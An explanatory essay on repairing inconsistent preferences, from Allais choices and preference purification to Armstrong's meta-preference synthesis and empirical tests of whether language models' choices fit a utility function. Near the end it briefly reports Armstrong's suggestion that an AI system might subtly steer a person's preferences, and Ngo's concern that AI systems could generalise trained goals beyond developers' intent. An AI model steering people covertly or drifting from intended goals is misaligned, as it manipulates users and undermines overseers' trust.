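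Another difficulty for Buchak's theory is that a gamble's value can depend on how finely one describes its outcomes. For example, a million dollars might have utility 1 when treated as a single outcome. If it is equally likely to lead to a life with utility 0.5 or 1.5, its expected utility is still 1, but its risk-weighted utility falls to 0.5 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.75. Unlike expected utility theory, Buchak's theory therefore needs a rule for how finely to describe outcomes.

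These replies challenge Buchak's theory, but they don't show that the usual Allais answers are mistakes. Whether they are mistakes matters in practice. The patient with back pain had a corrected utility of 0.63, so expected utility would recommend a treatment with a 70% chance of a cure and a 30% chance of death. But she asked for a 90% chance of success under one question and 82% under the other. She would give the same answers whether she overestimates small risks or understands them and cares more about the worst outcome. In the first case, the correction gives her what she would want if she understood the odds. In the second, it recommends a gamble with her life that she has good reason to refuse.

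## Who or what decides which preference gives way?

Someone or something has to decide whether to correct the back-pain patient's answers, and which of the three preferences in the cycle of flats to drop. An analyst could decide by working out what the person really wants, or the person could decide after thinking it over. A procedure could also decide, by giving more or less weight to each preference according to what the person thinks of it.

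### Is there a true preference beneath the errors?

The swaps index can recover a person's true preference ordering from their errors only if such an ordering exists. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists' reliance on this assumption. Purifying someone's preferences means treating their inconsistent choices as mistakes, then reconstructing what they would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent is supposed to have consistent preferences, but nobody has explained why it would or how it reasons.

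In a 1990 experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Psychologists can explain the gap by the fact that losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one, but this doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high.

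Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake when it is displayed prominently on the cafeteria counter. Even if Joe had Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, it is hard to see why the cake's position would stop affecting him. He already knows what cream cake is, and seeing it up close may simply make him want it more. If so, removing every error of reasoning would still not give him a consistent preference.

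They accept that some choices can be called mistakes. Energy companies sometimes sell the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Those offers can be ranked objectively from the lowest bill to the highest, but there is no such ranking for cake or mugs, or for flats that differ in cost, space and location.

If this criticism succeeds, economists need another way to measure welfare. They want to respect people's own judgements, but as Thoma (2020) points out, people's choices change with differences in context that don't seem relevant.

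The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification. He defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person thinks relevant to how much they value the options. He argues that such rankings must be transitive because "more valuable overall" is a transitive relation. On this definition, at least one of the three answers about flats A, B and C does not express a preference, but the definition doesn't identify which one. Hausman's *On the Econ within* (2016) questions three criticisms that he finds in Infante and colleagues' paper: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying purified preferences. In a reply also called *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

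*The Econ within or the Econ above* answers the criticism by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to meet a structural standard, nobody needs to imagine an inner agent who reasons its way to them. This answers the psychological objection but makes the standard easier to meet. Because every consistent ordering meets it, the standard requires a repair but doesn't determine which one.

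### One behaviour, many explanations

Even if a person has a true preference, an observer may be unable to find it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. An observer has to infer both from behaviour alone.

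Suppose someone always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Here are five explanations.

| | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Follows a fixed habit for each pair |
| 2 | To make exactly these three choices | Does whatever they want most |
| 3 | To avoid exactly these three choices | Does whatever they want least |
| 4 | A, then B, then C | Takes the better flat, but a bias makes them take C over A |
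| 5 | C, then B, then A | Takes the worse flat, but a bias makes them take C over A |

All five predict the same behaviour but support different repairs. Under the fourth, the preference for C over A is the mistake, while under the fifth it is correct and the other two preferences are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. They prove it in one line, by choosing the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A wrong guess can also lead to poor results. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever a helper does, there is some possible reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least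 half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue in two steps that this doesn't help:

- Any explanation that fits the behaviour also generates it, since one only has to run the planner on the reward function. A description of the behaviour is therefore hardly longer than the shortest explanation.
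- Explanations like the first three need only a few more lines than a description of the behaviour. They are therefore close to the shortest possible.

Explanations like the fifth are a separate problem. Each is a sensible explanation with both the reward function and the planner's response to it reversed, which makes the program barely longer. Favouring simpler explanations therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

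These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name, so the argument applies only to languages that Armstrong and Mindermann would call reasonable. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. It is about as short as the others for three choices between flats. But they argue, plausibly, that for a whole person it would have to include many details about bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

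Asking the person does not solve the observer's problem, because "what the person would do in every situation" already includes what they would say. The statement "taking C was a mistake" is therefore one more action to explain, and someone who wants the opposite of what they choose might also say the opposite of what they think. The theorem does not cover evidence about how the brain produces a choice, but anyone using that evidence must still assume which brain processes count as preferences.

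Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or rationality that don't come from the observations. People make such assumptions constantly. Most of us would immediately reject the fifth explanation, and we often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

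### Assuming particular biases

With enough assumptions, an observer can get definite answers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for three departures from perfect choice: random noise, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which makes a reward especially tempting when it is close. Their program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and updates the probability of each using Bayes' rule:

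P(combination | actions) ∝ P(actions | combination) × P(combination).

The actions are walks across a small map with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, passes close to a doughnut shop and goes in. A perfectly consistent person would either have continued to the café or gone to the nearer doughnut shop from the start. The program infers that Alice either chooses very noisily or failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

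Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts. She may have foreseen the temptation. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, another possible explanation is that she was heading there and didn't know it was closed. The program gives some probability to each explanation.

In a third example, someone eats doughnuts on two of three trips and goes to the café on the other. A model without temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program, which includes temptation, gives a probability of only 0.59 that they prefer the café, though this rises if one assumes in advance that very noisy choice is less likely. So the minority choice can reveal the true preference, but only if the majority choices fit a known bias.

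Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of Alice's and Beth's walks on a scale from 1 to 3. The participants knew that both walkers had accurate information, and they had seen earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth, which matches the program's inferences. This shows that the program's assumptions about temptation match people's, but not that those assumptions are true. Participants could also rate a desire for variety as an explanation. The program's model doesn't include that desire, so it would have to attribute choices made for variety to temptation, false belief or noise.

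The theorem doesn't apply to the method because Evans and colleagues decided in advance which planners to consider, none of which always picks what the person likes least. For the flats, an analyst would similarly have to propose a bias that affects one pair and not the others, or else guess which preference to drop. For example, if C has flattering photographs and the person looked at them only when comparing it with A, the preference for C over A should probably give way.

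### Asking people to revise their choices

The observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and could take them from the person. *Who accepts Savage's axiom?*, a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, reports an experiment using the Allais choices, which conflict with an axiom that the statistician Leonard Savage defended, a version of independence. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational. Some changed their minds after Slovic and Tversky argued for one side, but many continued to violate the axiom after hearing the case for it. Economists often took such results as evidence that the violations express real preferences.

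Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, returned to the question with a more careful design. They count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the axiom and what their choices imply. The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants decided which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included six standard axioms, among them transitivity, independence and always taking a lottery that is clearly better. Selecting a rule had consequences. If it determined the payment, the rule made the relevant choice for the participant.
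2. Participants chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The choices gave them opportunities to break the axioms.
3. Participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do some of both, or leave the conflict in place.

About 85% of participants wanted their choices made for them according to a given axiom, but they broke the axioms about as often as those who preferred to choose for themselves. When participants saw that their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom, they changed the choices to fit it in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they kept both.

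The 47% figure is good evidence that some violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, but not that most are. The cases where people kept both the rule and the choice that violated it are hard to interpret. These people may have thought the rule was right in general but wrong here, or they may not have cared enough to change anything.

Other researchers have since checked the study's calculations and repeated the experiment, paying more attention to differences between axioms. Those differences could matter a great deal, because someone who picks a lottery that is worse in every respect will probably recognise the mistake, whereas someone who gives the usual Allais answers can defend both, as Allais did.

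### Endorsement or pressure?

People may revise their answers because they think they should, or because they think the experimenter wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to limit this pressure. Participants could resolve a conflict in either direction or leave it unresolved. The list of rules also included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will get C in a choice between A and C. Participants selected these control rules only about 10% of the time, so they weren't accepting every rule they saw.

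Participants' choices of control rules also show some confusion or deference. In their online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% of participants selected all six axioms, but 35.5% also selected at least one of the opposites. Only 39% selected all six and none of the opposites.

A shorter online experiment on the independence axiom gives another reason for caution. Participants who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom. They may have made more mistakes and been glad to correct them, but they may also have been quicker to defer to a rule shown on screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat this analysis as only suggestive.

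In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) also asked people for their preferences about axioms and gambles, then let them revise any that conflicted. In the 2026 version, they observe that earlier experiments all involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck introduce the axioms abstractly before people have seen what they imply, and another group confronts participants directly. The control rules don't fully address this concern, because an experimenter can have more influence through a rule that sounds reasonable than through one that sounds absurd.

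Over a third of conflicts remained, which suggests that the pressure wasn't overwhelming. A stronger test would be to invite people back some weeks later and see whether those who revised their choices follow the axiom in new ones. If they revised only to be polite, they would probably break it as often as before.

Sincerely endorsing transitivity isn't enough to repair a cycle. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, the transitivity rule takes two choices as given and makes the third. If it starts from A over B and B over C, it picks A over C and overturns the preference for C over A. If it starts from C over A and A over B, it picks C over B and overturns the preference for B over C. So when a person lets the rule decide, whoever chose the order of the questions determines which preference gives way.

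### Protecting some preferences from change

In the 1990s, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed formal models of preference change that explicitly represent the decision about which preference gives way. Their operations include revision, in which an agent accepts a new preference and adjusts the old ones to fit, and contraction, in which an agent gives up a preference without adopting the opposite one.

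Suppose the person has settled on the ordering A, B, C, D and then becomes convinced that C is better than A. They could move C to the top, which gives C, A, B, D and overturns their preference for B over C. Or they could move A down, which gives B, C, A, D and overturns their preference for A over B. Each revision overturns one preference besides the one they meant to change, so a rule of making the smallest change can't choose between them. The model also needs to specify which preferences should give way first. For example, if the preference for B over C gives way before the preference for A over B, the person moves C to the top.

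Contraction requires a similar choice. Suppose the person no longer thinks A is better than C, but doesn't think it is worse either. They can't drop only the preference for A over C, because preferring A to B and B to C implies it, so they have to drop one of those as well.

Revision always keeps the new preference, so the result depends on the order in which preferences are formed. Someone who forms the preference for C over A last will keep it, but might have lost it had they formed it first. This makes sense if the latest preference reflects new information, such as a rent increase, but much less sense if an interviewer happened to ask about C and A last. Hansson's formal model therefore takes the priorities from outside and works out what follows from them.

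### Weighting preferences by preferences about them

Stuart Armstrong, one of the two authors of the theorem about simplicity, proposes to take the priorities from the person's own opinions about their preferences. Someone might like bacon, want to be slim, and also think that short-term pleasures should count for less. The last of these is a meta-preference, a preference about preferences. Armstrong's aim is a single utility function for one person at one time. In outline, the steps are:

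1. Collect partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. They come from the person's own mental picture of the world, and short hypothetical questions can add more.
2. Give each preference a weight for how strongly the person holds it, and extend it to situations they haven't considered.
3. Let meta-preferences raise or lower these weights.
4. Add up the weighted preferences.
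5. Let the person's views about the method, such as a wish for simple values, change how the earlier steps work.

In the first step, Armstrong avoids the problem raised by his own theorem by defining preferences by what goes on in a person's mind instead of by behaviour alone. He accepts that this is a normative assumption.

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), an early version of the proposal, gives a rule for the third step. Put all the person's values, including the meta-preferences, in some order. Then work through the list and compute

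adjusted weight of v = max(0, weight of v + Σ adjusted weight of v′ × endorsement of v by v′),

where the sum covers the values v′ that come before v. An endorsement is negative if v′ counts against v. The weight can't fall below zero, because not wanting to care about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

The order affects the result because a meta-preference can change only the values that come after it. For example, cost, space and location each had a weight of 1 in the earlier table, and C beat B by 240 to 215. If the person thinks they care too much about location, we can model this as a meta-preference with a weight of 0.5 and an endorsement of −1 for location.

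| Position of the meta-preference | Weight of location | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After location | 1 | 180 | 215 | 240 |
| Before location | 0.5 | 150 | 205 | 190 |
| Average over all orders | 0.75 | 165 | 210 | 215 |

Armstrong averages over every possible order, which leaves C slightly ahead. B would win if meta-preferences always came first. Under averaging, B overtakes C once the starting weight of the meta-preference exceeds 0.625. In a later version, Armstrong arranges meta-preferences in levels, each of which can change only the levels below it.

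Averaging the results of different orderings is useful when values count against each other. Suppose two values have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and each has an endorsement of −1 for the other. If the stronger comes first, its weight stays at 0.6 and the other's falls to zero. If the weaker comes first, its weight stays at 0.5 and the stronger's falls to 0.1. The averages are 0.35 for the stronger and 0.25 for the weaker, so both survive and neither weight depends on an arbitrary place in the list. A reader suggests using levels instead, and adding more levels to see where the weights settle, but acknowledges that they may never settle and may instead alternate between one set of weights at odd levels and another at even levels.

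The AI system that computes a person's weights also has to assign them to things the person has never thought about. Armstrong's example is liposuction. Someone who first hears of it as a way for lazy people to cheat may come to oppose it, while someone who first hears of it as a way for efficient people to optimise may not. He proposes averaging over futures in which the person forms an opinion without undue influence from the system. He says that these futures still have to be defined and that the definition, which would determine many of the results, is vital.

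Correcting a false belief behind a preference can likewise lead to several outcomes. Suppose someone thinks it is fine to eat pigs but wrong to reshape the human body, because humans have souls and pigs don't. If they stop believing in souls, they might decide that minds matter and stop eating pigs. They might instead decide that no alteration of the body is wrong, or keep both preferences and defend them as natural and traditional. Armstrong would have the system predict which of these the person would choose.

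### Objections to the synthesis

Armstrong defends the method's many arbitrary choices by aiming for an adequate result rather than an ideal one. Different orders and weights would give different utility functions, but he expects them all to avoid disaster, because a strong preference against disaster would carry a large weight. This is reassuring about extreme outcomes but doesn't help decide between ordinary ones, such as whether the person should live in B or C.

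One reader asks what the method would do with John, who picks at random between sleeping, collecting flowers and killing cats. John has no values, but the method might construct some for him anyway. Armstrong replies that any system has to start with assumptions that fit most people, and that it would have difficulty with John. The same problem would arise whenever ordinary people act on reflex.

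Another reader doubts that a machine could carry out the second step. This reader values positive conscious experience but can't say which physical systems have it, and finding out seems to require philosophy and not just more data. Armstrong agrees that current machine learning can't do this, though he treats it as a problem about what the person's concepts refer to. The same reader worries that many people's meta-preferences are poor guides. Armstrong accepts that the method would give a bigoted person a bigoted utility function, unless the bigotry rested on a factual error. Anyone who thinks some moral views are simply true will find this a serious fault.

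The person may also reject the result. Many people dislike being told what they really want, and some would object to any answer just because a machine had computed it. Armstrong has no settled solution, but he suggests involving the person in the process. He also suggests that the system might subtly steer their preferences towards the answer if it seemed safe. A reader objects that people who discovered the steering would trust the system less, and that steering would defeat the purpose of letting the person's own opinions decide.

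### Reflection and simplification

In reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people decide for themselves what to revise. They compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and adjust either until the two agree. Suppose the person choosing a flat adopts the principle that space matters most. That principle ranks the flats B, C, A, which reverses their preference for A over B. They might accept the new order, or they might decide that a preference worth 9 is too strong to give up and revise the principle instead. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did something similar on a small scale when they changed either their choices or the axiom.

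Reflective equilibrium does not permanently protect any preference or fix weights in advance. Its weakness is that people may reach different conclusions if they start with different judgements or consider the principles in a different order. Armstrong and Mindermann mention it among proposals that remain underdefined and disputed.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI alignment, describes a process he calls value systematisation. An agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader, much as physicists came to treat older laws as special cases of more general ones. The person might conclude, for example, that they cared about cost, space and location only because each affected their free time and comfort. They would then judge flats by free time and comfort, and treat any preference that didn't fit as a mistake.

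Ngo predicts how values will change but does not recommend the change. He is concerned that AI systems might simplify the goals they learn in training into broader ones that their developers never intended. In reflective equilibrium, a firm judgement about one case can override an elegant principle, but in systematisation, an agent may drop even a judgement it once held strongly if doing so would make its remaining values much simpler.

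Armstrong wants to avoid that kind of loss, and warns that elegant theories of value tend to leave out much of what people care about. But he also describes people who want their values to be simple. They would much prefer a moral theory that is 100% total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, to one that is 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else. A weighted sum that gives every other value a small share can't satisfy them.

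## Are the preferences of language models consistent enough for a utility function?

Researchers can test a language model's consistency far more thoroughly than a person's. A model can answer the same question hundreds of times without getting tired or remembering its earlier answers, and for some models researchers can see the exact probability of each answer. In these studies, a model "prefers" A to B if it picks A more often, whether or not it wants anything.

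### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argued that language models have preferences coherent enough for a utility function, and that this coherence grows with scale. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug, receiving $5,000, or physicists discovering a new particle. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and had them choose by answering "A" or "B". Each model saw a pair 20 times, ten in each order, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. By default, the method uses roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

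They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and its own spread σ(x):

p(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)).

They tested the fitted utility function by checking how often it predicted the model's majority choice on pairs left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o it was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for simulated coin tosses. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). For the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes.

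However, accuracy can be high and the cycle rate low even when every outcome belongs to a cycle. Suppose 30 outcomes fall into ten groups of three, and a model ranks the groups consistently but has cyclic preferences within each group. The best-fitting ordering still matches 425 of the 435 comparisons (97.7%), and only 10 of the 4,060 possible sets of three are cyclic. When most comparisons are as easy as a mug against $5,000, these measures show that a model has a broad ranking, but not that its close comparisons are consistent.

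### Predicting further choices

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcomes: saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and policy proposals. Across the 28 fits, one for each model and kind of outcome, the average accuracy on held-out choices was 0.944 and the lowest was 0.889. So the original finding holds for models from several developers.

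Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the fitted utilities affect a model's behaviour. They asked each model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its own ranking. A panel of other models then compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the outcome's rank made no detectable difference.

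The models could have written better entries. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons against entries written without the urging. Some promised outcomes did affect their writing, since entries written to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no promised outcome. The utilities therefore predict how a model will answer more questions of the same kind, but not how well it will work. This isn't evidence of inconsistency, because a person could rank charities consistently and write an equally good essay for any of them.

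### Transitivity after averaging

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested transitivity directly. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and how much the return varies. They looked at sets of three portfolios where the model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and counted how often it also preferred the first to the third. Someone tossing coins would do so half the time. Eleven of the models scored between 0.957 and 1.000. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its table has 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.)

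Buchanan and Foster averaged each model's answers over both orders of presentation before calculating these scores. Position strongly affected the answers before averaging. When both options were the same portfolio, most models nearly always picked the same label. On a scale from 0 (always choosing one label) to 1 (an even split), nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1.

The models also failed a test of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. The average score for Gemma 4 31B corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, and the score for Llama 3.1 8B, the most stable model, to a factor of about 1.2. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not.

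They play down the position bias because it makes no difference which of two identical portfolios a model picks. But when a model values two different portfolios almost equally, their order can decide the choice, and asking only once doesn't show whether it did.

### Transitivity in one set of questions at a time

Wasson and colleagues, who didn't average before testing, gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and not causing physical harm. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, from severe to mild, and showed each model every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's output.

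| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| The majority choices fit one ordering | 36 of 60 |
| The model follows one ordering at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities fit a mixture of orderings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the three tests in 10, 6 and 5 of its 12 sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 never fitted a mixture.

A 60% pass rate for a single ordering is far above chance. If a model made each of the 21 majority choices by coin toss, only about one set in 400 would fit a single ordering. The test is also strict, because a cycle in any of the 35 possible groups of three principles makes the whole set fail. The models clearly rank these wrongs to some extent, but often not completely.

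The low pass rate for mixtures should also be interpreted carefully, because a model with one fixed ordering can fail the triangle inequality if its error rates differ between pairs. Wasson and colleagues have exact probabilities, so they count even tiny violations. A model that chooses x over y and y over z 99.9% of the time, but x over z only 95% of the time, would fail.

The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, causing physical harm moved from worst to second least bad, although the descriptions were the same.

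### One noisy ordering or several?

Random errors could explain some of these inconsistencies. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a model with independent random errors is enough. They had seven language models that anyone can download compare every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists. The questions were which joke is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

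Every independent-noise model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the researchers measured how far the language models' choices fell short of it. They rejected independent noise in nearly all cases because the shortfall exceeded what sampling error alone would produce. The excess remained when they held the instructions and order fixed. It ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, or about nine percentage points per set of three. The test approximates each item's value by its average win rate, so the smallest excesses are less convincing than the largest.

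One violation was a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues include Mazeika and colleagues' model among those they reject, but it gives each outcome its own spread, so it isn't strictly an independent-noise model. Suppose x, y and z have average values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and spreads of 0.2, 0.2 and 2. The model predicts that x beats y 96% of the time but beats z only 69% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. The 2025 fit is therefore compatible with some violations, but not with majority cycles like the one above, because in the model the option with the higher average value always wins more than half the time.

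As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fit a model with up to five orderings. For each answer, it draws an ordering k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ the answer is then a coin toss, and otherwise it follows a Bradley–Terry model with its own values θₖ. The probability of choosing x over y under ordering k is

pₖ(x,y) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y)))).

They summarise each fit by its effective number of orderings,

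exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ).

Two equally likely orderings count as 2, while two with probabilities of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
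| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting algorithm converged poorly.

The highest counts are the least reliable. When Chawla and colleagues tried the method on artificial data, it recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. This affects the four fits in the table with an effective number above four, because they require five orderings.

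The method found only one ordering for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives (a count of 1.00), but the model's excess violation there is 0.077, one of the largest in the study. A single Bradley–Terry ordering can't produce such violations, even with added coin tosses, so something else must cause them, such as errors that are correlated across items or real cycles. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correlated errors from multiple orderings.

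The best evidence for several orderings is that they help predict choices on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices as well as or better than a single ordering, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. It had little or no advantage on jokes and cities. The paper's explanation is that those fits are close to a single ordering, but several of them have effective counts of around 3 or more orderings, so the extra orderings may not mean much there.

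Some of the orderings resemble moral views. The single ordering for Gemma 4 31B favours children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, and correlates at 0.68 with the most common of three orderings fitted to human answers. Other orderings seem to reflect confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Several orderings are therefore not enough to show that a model has several sets of values.

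Mixtures predict well in Chawla and colleagues' study but fit only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets. These results are compatible because a mixture can predict better than a single ordering without fitting exactly. Chawla and colleagues also pool answers across different instructions and both orders in their main analysis, and pooled answers tend to fit a mixture more easily.

### Making one option better

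A utility function should also give sensible predictions when the options change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. After checks, they kept 100 series. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. Against the same alternative, a consistent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

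When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one more than 90% of the time. But when they compared each version in a series with a fixed alternative, the rate at which they chose the statement rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of the series, on average. So a model might prefer an improved version of A to the original, yet choose the original over B more often than it chooses the improved version over B.

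| Model | Consistent series, reasoning off | Consistent series, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

This measure can be too harsh or too lenient. A series fails if the model picks A even one fewer time out of 20 at any step, even if its choices of A rise strongly overall. But a series passes if the choices never change, so a model that always picks B, however much A improves, gets a perfect score for that series. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its average choices change notably little across the seven versions. The researchers also used that model to write the versions, which could have helped it. A separate test found a significant upward trend in 77.2% of series. Most models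 do respond to improvements, but not reliably at every step.

### Putting a price on preferences

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested the strength of preferences as well as their direction. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for judgements in dollars about flights, apartments and hotels, so the models were estimating someone else's preferences. One question format asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other gave two items with their prices and asked how much the price of one would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

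A model's answers to different questions about the same preferences should agree. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay 2,000 a month for flat A and 1,900 for flat B, and the rents are 1,800 and 1,750. A is then worth 200 more than its rent and B is worth 150 more, so B's rent would have to fall by 50 to make B as attractive as A. If the model instead estimates that B's rent could rise by 30 before the flats were equally attractive, the two answers differ by 80 and favour different flats.

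Ford and colleagues gave each item its own value, without assuming which features matter, and looked for the values that best fitted the average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups. After correcting for the number of tests, they could reject a single utility function in all nine groups for five of the models and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. Typical errors were 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen had the largest error for hotels, so it probably had fewer rejections because its answers were noisier, not because they were more consistent.

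The two formats gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured different options in 2% to 13%. The researchers also compared each direct judgement between two offers with the sum of two other judgements, one between the first offer and a third, and one between the third and the second. These differed significantly in 6% to 69% of cases, but the differences were usually smaller than those between the formats.

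The test assumes that someone's utility is the value of an item minus its price, which ignores the effects of wealth and tight budgets. The coffee mug experiment suggests that people would probably fail it too. Ford and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't show whether the models are less consistent than the people whose preferences the models estimate.

### How all these results can be true

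A single set of choices can pass the easier tests and fail the others. Suppose a model compares flats A, B and C, and these are the percentages of the time it picks the flat named first in each row:

| Comparison | When that flat is listed first | When it is listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| B over C | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| A over C | 100% | 20% | 60% |

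The language model's average choices contain no cycle, and the ordering A, B, C predicts every majority choice. But A beats C less often than it beats B, which no independent-noise model allows. Listing order also matters so much that the language model usually picks C over A when C is listed first. If every question lists the worse flat first, the language model's majority choices fit the opposite ordering, C, B, A.

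The strengths could be inconsistent too, since HodgeRank can leave a residual even when the ranking contains no cycle.

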